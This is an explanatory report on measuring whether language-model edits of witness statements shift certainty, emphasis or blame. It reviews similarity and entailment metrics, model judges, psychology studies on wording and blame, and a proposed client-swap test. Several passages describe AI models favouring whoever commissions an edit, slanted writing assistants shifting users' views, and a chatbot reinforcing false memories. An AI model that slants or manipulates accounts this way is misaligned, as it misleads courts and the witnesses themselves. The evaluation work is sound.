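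To measure embedding similarity, a model turns each text into a long list of numbers, and texts about similar things get similar lists even when their wording differs. Researchers usually compare the lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction and around 0 when they are unrelated. Both versions of the accident mention a forklift, a shelf, falling boxes and a yellow line, so they would probably count as very similar.

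Belem and colleagues built a test set that shows what this measure misses. They had GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro take scientific findings and change how certain the findings sounded, while altering as few words as possible. The median similarity between the original and altered findings was close to 1. The researchers reasonably used this figure to confirm that the subject matter hadn't changed, but anyone who used it to confirm that the meaning hadn't changed would have approved nearly all the altered findings.

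*Voice Under Revision* comes close to doing this. GPT-5.4's versions of the personal stories had an average similarity to the originals of 0.90, compared with 0.85 for Claude's, 0.84 for Gemini's and 0.22 for random pairs of texts. The paper concludes that the models mainly changed style, not content. But the same rewrites lost phrases like "I saw" and words like "because". A similarity of 0.84 is good evidence that a rewrite tells the same story, but weak evidence that it keeps what the narrator saw or who caused what.

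In *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, summaries for defence and private lawyers included fewer of the facts than those for judges, but scored higher on similarity to the court's decision (about 0.75, compared with about 0.66). Length might explain this for o1, whose summaries for lawyers were much longer, but Llama's were only slightly longer and the gap was about the same. A law firm that chose the summary with the highest similarity score would therefore tend to choose a partisan one.

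### Does the original support the edit?

Other measures check individual statements. An entailment model predicts whether one passage implies another, contradicts it or does neither. SummaC, from 2022, applies such a model to pairs of sentences from a document and its summary. The slightly older QAGS and QuestEval turn the summary into questions and compare the answers found in the two texts. Claim-by-claim checkers split a text into claims and look for support for each one. MiniCheck, a small model from 2024, can check for support one sentence at a time.

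These tools generally start with the new text and look for support in the old one. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, compute the score like this:

score = average, over the sentences of the summary, of the best support found in the source

A sentence that the summary leaves out doesn't enter the average, so leaving it out costs nothing.

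The employer's version makes four claims: the worker stepped over the line, the forklift was reversing, something struck the shelf, and boxes fell. The worker's account supports all but the first. "Might have stepped" doesn't imply "stepped", and a good entailment model should detect this. But leaving Dave out doesn't make any claim fail. If Dave reversed the forklift into the shelf, then something struck the shelf. Questions drawn from the edit have the same weakness. The answer to "What was struck?" is "the shelf" in both texts, and none of the questions is about who was driving.

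Checking whether the original account supports the edited one can catch a removed hedge, because the claim is now stronger than its source. The check can't catch lost blame if the edit only deletes things, such as an actor, a cause or an injury, because the weaker claim still follows from the original.

Running the check in the opposite direction, to see whether the edited version implies the original, solves this. The employer's version doesn't imply that Dave reversed into the shelf, that the boxes came down on the worker or that the forklift might have been going too fast, and all three are real losses. But a reverse check also flags everything an editor cuts for good reason, so it will always produce a long list for a summary, though the list should be short for a tidied statement.

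### How stable are the scores?

Mujahid and colleagues tested six measures for false alarms by having GPT-4o rewrite expert-written summaries in seven ways that were supposed to preserve the meaning. The table gives the average scores for summaries of judgments by the European Court of Human Rights, where the scores were least stable overall. On every measure, a higher score is meant to indicate a more faithful summary.

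| Measure | Original | Paraphrased | Shortened | Unrelated source sentence added | Reworded with negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARTScore | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| SummaC-ZS | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| AlignScore | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| UniEval | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| MiniCheck | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.40 |

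Paraphrasing alone lowered AlignScore from 0.52 to 0.38. Adding an unrelated sentence from the judgment raised five of the six scores. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024) had already asked whether people could game such measures, for instance by adding an empty phrase like "the document discusses". An employer might be able to raise a slanted statement's score by copying in another harmless sentence from the worker's account while still leaving Dave out.

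The scores in the last column may be correct, even though they look like the worst failure. GPT-4o was supposed to add negatives that cancelled out, as in "not inexpensive" for "expensive". In an example from the paper's scientific texts, it instead changed a statement that certain systems "learn from observations" to say that they "do not learn from observations". A rewrite that reverses the meaning like this should get a lower score. Mujahid and colleagues acknowledge that no human checked whether the rewrites preserved the facts.

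The scores also depend on the settings. AlignScore gave the unaltered legal summaries 0.36 when it compared each sentence with single sentences from the judgment, and 0.64 when the comparison also included the two sentences on either side. So a court couldn't adopt a pass mark of, say, 0.5 without also fixing the settings. This would matter less for a three-sentence statement, because the software can process all of it at once.

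Paraphrasing hardly changed the UniEval and MiniCheck scores, which is a good sign. But stability under harmless edits doesn't prove that a measure can detect harmful ones, since a program that gave every text a score of 0.84 would also do perfectly on this test.

### Stories that contradict nothing

A check only for contradictions is weaker still. It would find none in the employer's version, because even "I stepped over the yellow line" does not contradict "I might have".

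Park and colleagues ran such a check on their retold news stories. Of the 1,445 stories about harmful events, such as frauds, killings and disasters, 562 contained nothing that contradicted the original article. At least one judge found an accountability distortion in 34.0% of these 562, compared with about 37% of all 1,445. Passing the check was therefore almost no evidence that a story had kept the blame where the article placed it.

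The two judges agreed on a distortion in only 27 of the 562 stories, about 5%. The contradiction check therefore misses some distortions, but the number depends heavily on whose judgement one accepts.

The share of passive verbs is an even worse guide. Passives made up 13.5% of verbs in the original articles, 11.4% in the summaries and 6.5% in the stories. Treating them as a sign of missing actors would have ranked the stories best, although the judges found a Vanishing Actor about six times as often in the stories as in the summaries. Counting passives would flag "the shelf was struck" in the employer's version but miss "the shelf gave way", which is active.

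### Kaliutau's test of model judges

Many organisations would ask another language model whether an edit preserves the meaning. Kaliutau tested this method in November 2026 with changes that the judging models should always have rejected.

Kaliutau made one change in each of 80 English passages. Forty of the changes affected how possible or necessary something was, 29 affected frequency or quantity (e.g. "some streams" became "all streams"), and 11 affected precision (e.g. "roughly 1.5 percent" became "exactly 1.5 percent").

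Each changed passage had two versions. One differed from the original only in the altered sentence. In the other, the model Gemma 4 31B reworded everything except the altered sentence. Four models then judged whether each version preserved the original's meaning. They also judged the reworded versions using a checklist that required them to examine every qualification, negation, frequency word and causal claim, and to reject any change in certainty.

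The table shows how often each judge wrongly approved a passage. The totals vary because some requests failed.

| Judge | Planted change only | Surrounding text reworded | Reworded, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 |

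Among passages with a usable verdict on both versions, rewording increased wrong approvals by 23 percentage points for GLM and 60 for DeepSeek, with the other two judges in between. Rewording never led a judge to reject a change it had approved before. This is a problem for checking testimony, because a model that edits a statement usually rewords most of it.

In one passage, "We often mistake familiarity for understanding" became "We always mistake familiarity for understanding". DeepSeek rejected the edit when this was the only change. When the passage was also reworded, DeepSeek approved it, calling the change a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift", but rejected the same text when given the checklist. Detecting the change and then dismissing it as minor may be unusual, since only 26 of the 166 explanations for wrongly approving reworded passages mention both the old word and the new one.

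The judges did very well on easy cases, accepting 909 of 924 passages in which the only change was an added heading and rejecting every passage that flatly contradicted the original. A company that tested its judge only on cases like these would conclude that the judge was almost perfect.

The experiment has several limits. Kaliutau had 24 of the reworded passages reviewed, and 20 contained another possible change of meaning. Approving those passages was therefore even less excusable, but the checklist may have worked partly by exposing the additional changes. A single annotator chose the planted edits, one model did all the rewording, and larger judges might do better. The test also included no thorough but faithful paraphrases, so it didn't measure how many of those the checklist would reject. Using the checklist, GLM rejected 8 of the 77 passages whose only change was a new heading, which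 suggests that it might reject a nontrivial number of faithful paraphrases too.

None of the planted changes removed an actor. The checklist tells judges to reject dropped facts, so it ought to help in the Dave example, but nobody has tested this.

### Judges that look for specific changes

Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, used a similar list on texts much closer to grievances. GPT-4o-mini rewrote consumers' complaints about US financial companies in the styles of people of different ages and backgrounds, with an instruction to preserve every fact. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.2 then listed any changes in details such as amounts, dates, responsibility, negation and certainty, and marked whether each could reasonably affect the remedy.

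One judge found changes that would affect the remedy in 3.3% of the rewrites, and the other found them in 11.7%. Both rates are fairly low, but a company could more than triple its reported error rate by switching judges. The rates also leave out changes that wouldn't affect the remedy in these disputes but could matter elsewhere. For example, removing "I think" may not matter in a dispute over a bank fee, but it could in an injury claim.

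A judge's instructions also have to specify which details are important. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tells its judge to call a summary faithful only if the document's main claim keeps its original strength, and to use a separate label if the claim has become weaker. But the summary may omit "peripheral details", such as the names of institutions. This works for a document with one main claim, but a statement has several, and the judge might treat the driver's name as peripheral.

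### Comparing certainty side by side

Belem and colleagues tried several measures of certainty before choosing one for their main results. They tested the measures on the altered findings, some of which were meant to sound more certain than the original, some less certain and some equally certain.

Other researchers had trained classifiers on human ratings of certainty. These classifiers, which score one text at a time, detected most decreases in certainty but few increases. This is a serious weakness because most of the models in the study raised certainty more often than they lowered it. In one case, "suggested the importance of" became "strongly support the importance of", but the certainty score rose only from 0.997 to 0.999 because the original was already near the maximum.

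Asking GPT-5.4 nano to rate each text from 0 to 1 didn't work either, because it often gave both versions the same number. A rating like this has no reference point, whereas a model that is given both texts together only has to pick the one that sounds more certain.

This worked much better. GPT-5.4 mini compared 100 pairs of each kind, each in both orders. It identified 99 of the 100 decreases and 91 of the 100 increases when it reasoned before answering, and 88 and 80 when it didn't. The method also agreed with human raters better than a trained classifier did.

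The model consistently rated one text as more certain in 13 of the 100 pairs that were supposed to be equally certain. Some of these differences may have been real, since the texts weren't identical, but the model does produce false alarms, and the distortion rates in the main study probably include some.

Each claim in an account has to be compared separately, because the employer's version removes one uncertain claim and makes another firm. Du and colleagues did this with medical conditions, checking whether each one was kept and, if so, how certain it now sounded. The same check on the warehouse account would mark the forklift's speed as missing and the step over the line as fully certain.

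Listing the changes is also more useful than averaging them, because a low average can hide problems in an individual witness's statement. *From Structured Records to Patient Narratives* (2026) scored certainty problems in 4,500 health summaries separately from other errors. The median score for these problems was zero for every model and setting, so a minority of the summaries accounted for the whole average.

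### Comparing who did what

*Evaluating Factual Consistency of Texts with Semantic Role Labeling* (2023) presents a measure called SRLScore that is better suited to blame. Software finds the verbs in each text and records who acted, what or whom they acted on, when and where, and whether the verb was negated. It then compares the records. For the forklift accident, a simplified comparison might look like this:

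| Event | Worker's account | Employer's version |
|---|---|---|
| The forklift reverses | Dave drives it | No driver |
| Something hits the shelf | Dave, with the forklift | Nobody and nothing named |
| The boxes fall | Onto the worker | No one underneath |
| Someone steps over the line | The worker | The worker |

Missing details are obvious when the events in the two versions match. But SRLScore doesn't record hedges or causes, so "I might have stepped" and "I stepped" produce the same record. It also has to recognise the same event in different words. In the story about the arrest in Cagliari, it would have to match "raped" with "escalated into an alleged sexual assault" before it could detect that the man had been left out.

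A language model can probably match events like these better than older software, but may not judge them consistently. In Park and colleagues' study, pairs of judges disagreed on 65.9% of the accountability judgements that involved a perpetrator.

### Which measures to combine

The table lists what each measure can be expected to detect. Several entries are inferences from how the measure works, because nobody seems to have tested these measures on edited testimony.

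| Measure | Emphasis | Certainty | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| Embedding similarity | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| Contradiction check | Misses omissions | Misses lost hedges | Misses removed actors |
| Questions drawn from the edit | Misses omissions | Uncertain | Misses removed actors |
| Claims in the edit checked against the original | Finds additions | Finds lost hedges | Misses removed actors |
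| Claims in the original checked against the edit | Finds omissions | Finds added hedges | Finds removed actors and causes |
| Model judge, general question | Uncertain | Often misses changes | Uncertain |
| Model judge with a checklist | Promising but untested | Good in one small test | Promising but untested |
| Count of passive verbs | No use | No use | Misleading |
| Side-by-side certainty comparison | No use | Good for single claims | No use |
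| Who-did-what comparison | Finds missing events | No use | Good if the events match |
| Favourability score | Shows whom omissions help | Poor | Partial |

No single measure covers all three columns well, but four of them together come close:

1. Split both texts into claims and check them in both directions.
2. For each claim that appears in both texts, compare the certainty side by side, in both orders.
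3. Compare who acts, who is affected and what causes what.
4. Label each change by which party it helps.

The last step adapts the favourability score from the Swiss court study, because the original counts only facts that survive with their meaning intact. On a strict reading, the employer's version keeps none of the three facts that help the worker. It doesn't keep the harmful one either, because it turns a possible step over the line into a definite one. The score would be 0 − 0 = 0, the same as for a balanced edit. Labelling the changes instead of the surviving facts avoids this problem, since all the important changes in the employer's version hurt the worker.

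None of the measures in the table records the order of events, even though the employer's version moves the mention of the yellow line from the end of the account to the beginning. Once software has matched the claims, it can easily compare their positions.

The combination could still make plenty of mistakes, especially if one model does all four steps and repeats its own errors. A good test would be to copy Kaliutau's method with real accounts, deliberately removing hedges and actors and breaking causal links, and to include faithful rewrites to count the false alarms. Until someone does this, an organisation should use the results to decide which sentences a person needs to compare, not to certify that an account is faithful.

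## Human studies and a test that swaps the commissioning party

A complete list of the changes in an edited statement wouldn't show which ones matter. If readers blame the worker equally with or without Dave, leaving him out is unfaithful but does little harm. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how wording affects readers and witnesses, often in studies about accidents, and some of their best-known results have held up better than others.

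### Verbs and remembered speed

Loftus and Palmer (1974), in *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, showed 45 students seven short films of car crashes and asked how fast the cars were going when they "hit" each other. The verb varied between groups of nine students. The average estimate was 40.8 mph for "smashed", 34.0 for "hit" and 31.8 for "contacted".

In a second experiment, 150 students watched a film of one crash and came back a week later. The film showed no broken glass, but 16 of the 50 students who had been asked about speed with the verb "smashed" reported seeing some. Only 7 of the 50 asked with "hit" did so, as did 6 of the 50 who hadn't been asked about speed. Loftus and Palmer suggested that the verb had merged with the students' memory of the crash.

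Later researchers have struggled to repeat the result about speed. Holmes, Kassin and Flusberg (2024), in *When does suggestive language shape memory for car accidents?*, showed a crash video to 1,204 people online and found no overall effect, even when they compared "smashed" with "contacted". They also list three earlier studies that found none. Zwaan, in *Replication Through a Kaleidoscope*, describes preparations for a much larger replication in about 20 languages, which has no results yet. Loftus told Zwaan that the original students may have heard glass breaking. If so, some of the false reports would have been reasonable guesses.

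In an exploratory analysis of Holmes and colleagues' experiments, people who wrote longer descriptions of the crash before the speed question were less likely to give higher speed estimates when the question used the word "smashed". A witness who writes a full account before anybody else rewords it might therefore be harder to sway. But asking people to write a description made no difference, and those who wrote more may just have paid closer attention.

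The evidence is better for the broader claim that false details can enter people's reports of what they saw. *The misinformation effect* (2026) confirms this, though part of the effect came from people giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

A judge or an insurer has to picture the accident from the statement, with no memory of it for the wording to distort. A side task in Holmes and colleagues' study is closer to that situation. Participants imagined a friend describing a crash they hadn't seen, and estimated the speed each verb implied. The average estimates were 60.9 mph for "smashed into", 44.7 for "hit" and 18.7 for "bumped into". Rating the verbs side by side probably exaggerated the differences. Even so, a single verb can apparently make a large difference to the speed readers picture when they have no other information.

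### Who acted, and who pays

The evidence on blame is stronger. In *How much for a transitive?*, Fausey and Boroditsky had 236 students read about a Mrs Smith who accidentally starts a fire in a restaurant. One version used the wording "she flopped her napkin on the centerpiece candle", and the other used "her napkin flopped on the centerpiece candle". Both sentences are active, and both versions describe the same damage.

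In a second study, 179 students learned that a panel had already rated Mrs Smith's blame as low, medium or high, and only had to decide how much she should pay. In a third study, 589 people online judged a real event, the 2004 Super Bowl performance in which Justin Timberlake pulled off part of Janet Jackson's costume and exposed her breast. The table gives the average answers.

| Question | The person acts | The object moves |
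|---|---|---|
| Mrs Smith's blame, from 1 to 7 | 4.83 | 4.01 |
| Her share of $1,500 in damage | $935 | $689 |
| Her share once a panel had rated her blame | $731 | $578 |
| Timberlake's share of the blame | 38.8% | 30.5% |
| Chance's share of the blame | 33.9% | 42.9% |

Many participants in the third study also watched a video of the incident, and the wording still made a difference. This suggests that camera footage of the warehouse might not cancel the effect of a statement that leaves out Dave.

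The wording didn't affect how much people blamed Jackson. Nearly all the blame Timberlake lost went to chance. "The shelf was struck" might likewise make the accident look like bad luck. It could also shift blame to the worker, since the employer's version shows only the worker doing anything. Fausey and Boroditsky didn't test that kind of edit.

Tonković, Vlašiček and Dumančić repeated the two restaurant studies with a large American sample and got the same results (*Preregistered direct replication of the linguistic frame effect on perceived blame*, 2022). Among Croatian students, the wording had a smaller effect on blame and none on financial liability. Posavec extended the Croatian work to other accidents and found that wording affected blame in only some of them and the penalty in none (*The role of linguistic agentivity in the attribution of blame*). So the effect seems real in English,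 but a result from one story may not apply to another.

Fausey and Boroditsky also looked at the records of London's Old Bailey court from 1674 to 1913. Cases whose records contained "burned it" ended in a guilty verdict 77% of the time, compared with 57% for "it burned". This doesn't prove that the wording caused the verdicts, because people may have said "burned it" when the defendant's guilt was more obvious. In *Does Linguistic Behavior Influence Blame and Punishment?*, participants were indeed more likely to describe someone as acting on an object if they thought the damage was intentional. An edit that changes a witness's verb can therefore remove a clue to what the witness believes happened.

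### Hedges and credibility

Hedges affect how much people trust a witness as well as what the witness seems to claim. In *Power of Language*, Conley, O'Barr and Lind (1978) studied more than 150 hours of recordings from criminal trials in North Carolina and argued that witnesses who spoke assertively seemed more credible than those who hedged and hesitated. *The Effects of Hedges and Hesitations On Impression Formation* (1987) found that speakers in a simulated trial seemed the most authoritative and attractive when they used few hedges and hesitations. Hedging and hesitating also affected whether listeners thought someone was guilty.

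More recent research has found similar results. JD Supra's *Witnesses Know That Certainty Matters* describes a 2022 study in which an eyewitness's certainty raised their credibility more than any other factor. But some people distrust a complainant in a sexual assault case who seems too sure of herself.

Deleting "I'm not sure" could therefore hurt the worker by turning a possibility into an admission and by making that admission more believable. Deleting "I think" from the remark about speed would help the worker's case in the same two ways. A witness may prefer the firmer version for this reason, so edits that the witness requests and approves can still mislead a court.

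Vocabulary may also affect credibility. In *Lexical Diversity Predicts Juror Perceptions of Written Eyewitness Statements*, Kendro (2026) asked 64 mock jurors to rate written statements. Several measures of length and vocabulary variety predicted how credible the statements seemed. Statements by native English speakers also got better ratings than those by second-language speakers, even after Kendro controlled for vocabulary. Language models tend to make vocabulary more varied, so polishing a statement with one might change how much readers trust it without altering its claims. Polishing might also reduce an unfair disadvantage for second-language writers, which is an argument for allowing it.

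### What slanted help does to the writer

An edit can also affect the person whose account it is. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant set up to favour one side. Their posts leaned towards the assistant's side, and so did their answers to a survey afterwards. A follow-up by Williams-Ceci and colleagues found similar shifts on other political and social issues, even when people were warned about the bias.

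Opinions about social media are probably easier to change than a memory of falling boxes. Chan and colleagues (2024) tested memory more directly by showing 200 people a video of an armed robbery. Some then answered questions from a chatbot based on a language model, including a few misleading ones, and the chatbot reinforced their wrong answers. This group formed more than three times as many false memories as people who weren't interviewed, and 1.7 times as many as people who answered the same questions in a survey. The false memories were still there a week later.

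The researchers in all these experiments slanted the tools on purpose. An ordinary edit involves no questioning of the witness and may contain only one wrong detail. But it is in the first person and looks like the witness's own work, so the witness may have less reason to doubt it. No one seems to have tested whether witnesses remember events differently after reading an edited version of their own statement.

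### How far raters agree

If wording affects readers, it seems natural to let people decide whether an edit is slanted. But people often disagree about the same text. Researchers measure this with statistics such as kappa, which compares how often raters agree with how often they would agree by luck:

kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two raters each call half of a set of edits slanted, they would agree on 50% of them by chance. If they actually agree on 75%, kappa is (0.75 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.5. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative score means worse than chance. Krippendorff's alpha uses a similar scale and also works for ratings with several ordered steps.

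Three of the studies closest to the editing of testimony report such figures.

| What people judged | Raters | Material | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which text sounds more certain | 129 online participants | 240 pairs of texts | alpha about 0.25 |
| Whether a summary favours the defence | 3 people with Swiss legal training | 5 criminal cases | kappa 0.47 |
| Whether a summary favours the plaintiff | The same 3 people | 5 private cases | kappa 0.28 |
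| Changes whose existence the model judges disputed | 3 authors of the study | 32 changes | kappa 0.38 |
| Changes whose justification the model judges disputed | The same 3 authors | 18 changes | kappa −0.07 |

The certainty figure comes from Belem and colleagues, the next two from *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, and the last two from Park and colleagues' news stories. The figures aren't directly comparable because the tasks and the choice of material differ. Park and colleagues chose changes their model judges had disagreed about, so people would probably agree more often about ordinary changes. The Swiss figures are very imprecise because they come from only ten cases.

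Averaging more raters can fix some of this disagreement. If alpha is treated as the reliability of one person's rating, which is only roughly right, a standard formula gives the reliability of an average of k people:

reliability = (k × 0.25) ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × 0.25)

The reliability of the average rating is 0.5 for three raters and 0.8 for twelve. A company that asks one manager whether an edit sounds more certain than the original is therefore using a poor test, and a panel of twelve would be much better. A model judge can also replace some of the panel, since the one in Belem and colleagues' study correlated at 0.47 with the average human rating, compared with 0.34 for a typical participant.

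More raters wouldn't settle which changes are justified. In Park and colleagues' 18 cases, one author accepted 15 of the changes as a natural result of the narrator's point of view, while another accepted only two. They had different standards for what a narrator may change, rather than making random mistakes about the text, so an average of their judgments would reflect neither standard. An organisation that trained its software on the majority verdict would be choosing one standard without saying so.

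A study of testimony can avoid much of this problem by asking narrower questions. Raters who are asked "Is this edit fair?" may apply their own standards, but they can answer "Who drove the forklift, according to this text?" from the text. For questions about what an edit may change, researchers could write rules in advance, for example that an editor may cut a repeated sentence but not a reason for doubt.

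A study can measure an edit's effect on readers even if they don't agree at all. In Fausey and Boroditsky's first study, individual blame ratings typically differed from the average by about 1.5 points, almost twice the effect of the wording. The effect was still clear because the researchers compared the averages of two large groups that read different versions.

### The same account for four clients

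In the missing experiment, researchers would give a model the same account several times with the same instruction, such as "Tidy up this statement without changing its meaning." They would change only the line that says who is asking: the worker who wrote the account, the employer, a neutral body such as a safety regulator, or nobody.

Before any editing, people would list the claims in the account and label those that help party A (the worker) or party B (the employer). Slant, like favourability in the Swiss study, is then

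S = (share of A's favourable claims kept) − (share of B's favourable claims kept)

and the effect of changing the client is

party-dependent drift = S when A asks − S when B asks

In an invented example, a longer version of the warehouse statement has ten claims that help the worker and five that help the employer.

| Who asks | Worker's claims kept | Employer's claims kept | S |
|---|---|---|---|
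| The worker | 9 of 10 | 4 of 5 | +0.1 |
| The employer | 7 of 10 | 5 of 5 | −0.3 |
| A safety regulator | 8 of 10 | 5 of 5 | −0.2 |
| Nobody named | 8 of 10 | 5 of 5 | −0.2 |

The party-dependent drift is 0.1 − (−0.3) = 0.4, so this model's edits favour whoever asks for them. But they also favour the employer when nobody is named. A worker who asks for the edit ends up only slightly ahead, because part of the gain offsets this constant drift.

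An unchanged statement keeps every claim, so it scores 1 − 1 = 0. This gives S a natural neutral point, which the scores for court summaries lacked.

S has the same limitation as the favourability score, because it counts an admission that has become firmer as a lost claim. Researchers should therefore score altered claims separately, by which party each alteration helps, and compare that score across clients too.

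A request that names no commissioning party may not be neutral. When someone pastes in a first-person statement without comment, a model may assume that the user wrote it. If so, its edits would resemble those made for the author, and edits made for the regulator would be the better comparison.

The accounts should come from both sides of disputes, for instance from Dave as well as the worker. If they all came from injured workers, a model that preserves more of a text when its author requests the edit would look like one that edits in its client's favor. Dave's statement would help distinguish the two, because preserving more of it would mostly help the employer.

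Models give different answers to the same request, so researchers should run each request several times. The difference between two edits for the same client shows how much variation to expect by chance. Researchers should also record refusals, because a model that edits the worker's statement for the worker but refuses to edit it for the employer is treating them differently, even though there is no second text to score.

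A good study would use both real grievances, with permission, and accounts of a filmed accident. The grievances would contain the doubts and arguments that people actually write. The film would let researchers check whether an edit made a statement less accurate, but volunteers who watch a film have nothing to lose and may hedge less about their own part in it.

### Readers, human editors and authors

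The study needs human readers to test whether a change affects a decision, because a list of claims can't show that. Each reader should see only one version of an account and not know who requested that version. Readers could divide 100% of the blame among the worker, Dave, the employer and chance. Chance should be an option because most of the blame taken off Timberlake went to it.

The study also needs human editors. Solicitors, HR staff and copy editors could receive the same accounts and the same instruction, with the client chosen at random. No editor should work on the same account for two clients, because they would notice the purpose of the test. If the model's party-dependent drift is 0.05 and the solicitors' is 0.2, replacing a solicitor with the model would make statements less partisan, though the model might still remove more hedges. If the copy editors' drift is zero, the model's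 0.05 can't be attributed to the task itself.

The people who wrote the accounts can judge whether a change misstates what they meant, which outside raters can't. They would see each edited version with the changes highlighted, without knowing who had asked for it, and mark the changes they reject. If a writer rejects more changes in the version edited for their opponent than in the one edited for them, that difference may matter even if S is the same for both.

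Authors aren't a perfect standard either. They may accept a false detail because it helps them, or because the edit has already influenced their memory. Researchers should therefore ask them what they remember before showing them any edit. Researchers could also plant a few false changes to check that the authors are reading carefully, and tell them afterwards. Some authors should see the changes highlighted, while others get a clean copy, as they would in real life. The difference between the two groups would show how many unwanted changes people would sign without noticing.

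### How many accounts the test needs

The number of accounts depends on how small a drift the researchers want to detect and how much the drift varies from one account to another:

number of accounts = (2.8 × standard deviation ÷ gap)²

The standard deviation measures that variation. The 2.8 comes from the conventional 5% risk of finding a drift that doesn't exist and 80% chance of detecting a real one. The Swiss court study found a gap of about 0.02 between opposing lawyers' summaries. If the standard deviation is 0.15, detecting a gap that small in edited statements takes (2.8 × 0.15 ÷ 0.02)² = 21² = 441 accounts.

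The 0.15 for variation between cases is an assumption, since the Swiss study didn't publish that figure. The table shows how much the answer depends on it.

| Gap to detect | Standard deviation 0.15 | Standard deviation 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 441 accounts | 1,764 accounts |
| 0.05 | 71 accounts | 283 accounts |
| 0.10 | 18 accounts | 71 accounts |

Short accounts will raise the standard deviation. Dropping a claim that helps the employer changes S by a full point if it is the only such claim in the statement, but by only 0.1 if there are ten. A pilot with about 50 accounts would give a usable estimate of the standard deviation before anyone paid for the full study.

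Each reader sees only one version, so the number of readers needs a separate calculation. In the Super Bowl study, wording moved Timberlake's share of the blame by about 8 points, and individual answers had a standard deviation of roughly 26. Detecting a difference that large between two groups takes about 2 × (2.8 × 26 ÷ 8)² ≈ 166 readers per group. Ordinary edits may well have smaller effects than sentences written to contrast, and detecting a 4-point difference would take four times as many readers. The readers should also be spread over many accounts, since the Croatian results suggest that the story makes a difference.

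With 441 accounts and four clients, one run requires 1,764 edits, which a model could finish in hours. Paying professionals to make the same edits would cost far more than using a model, so the human baseline would probably have to use fewer accounts and could only detect larger gaps.

With 441 accounts and a standard deviation of 0.15, the margin of error is about 0.014 either way, so even an average drift of zero would be useful. It would make it unlikely that the model's edits favour its clients by as much as 0.02 on average, at least for the kinds of account and request wording in the test.
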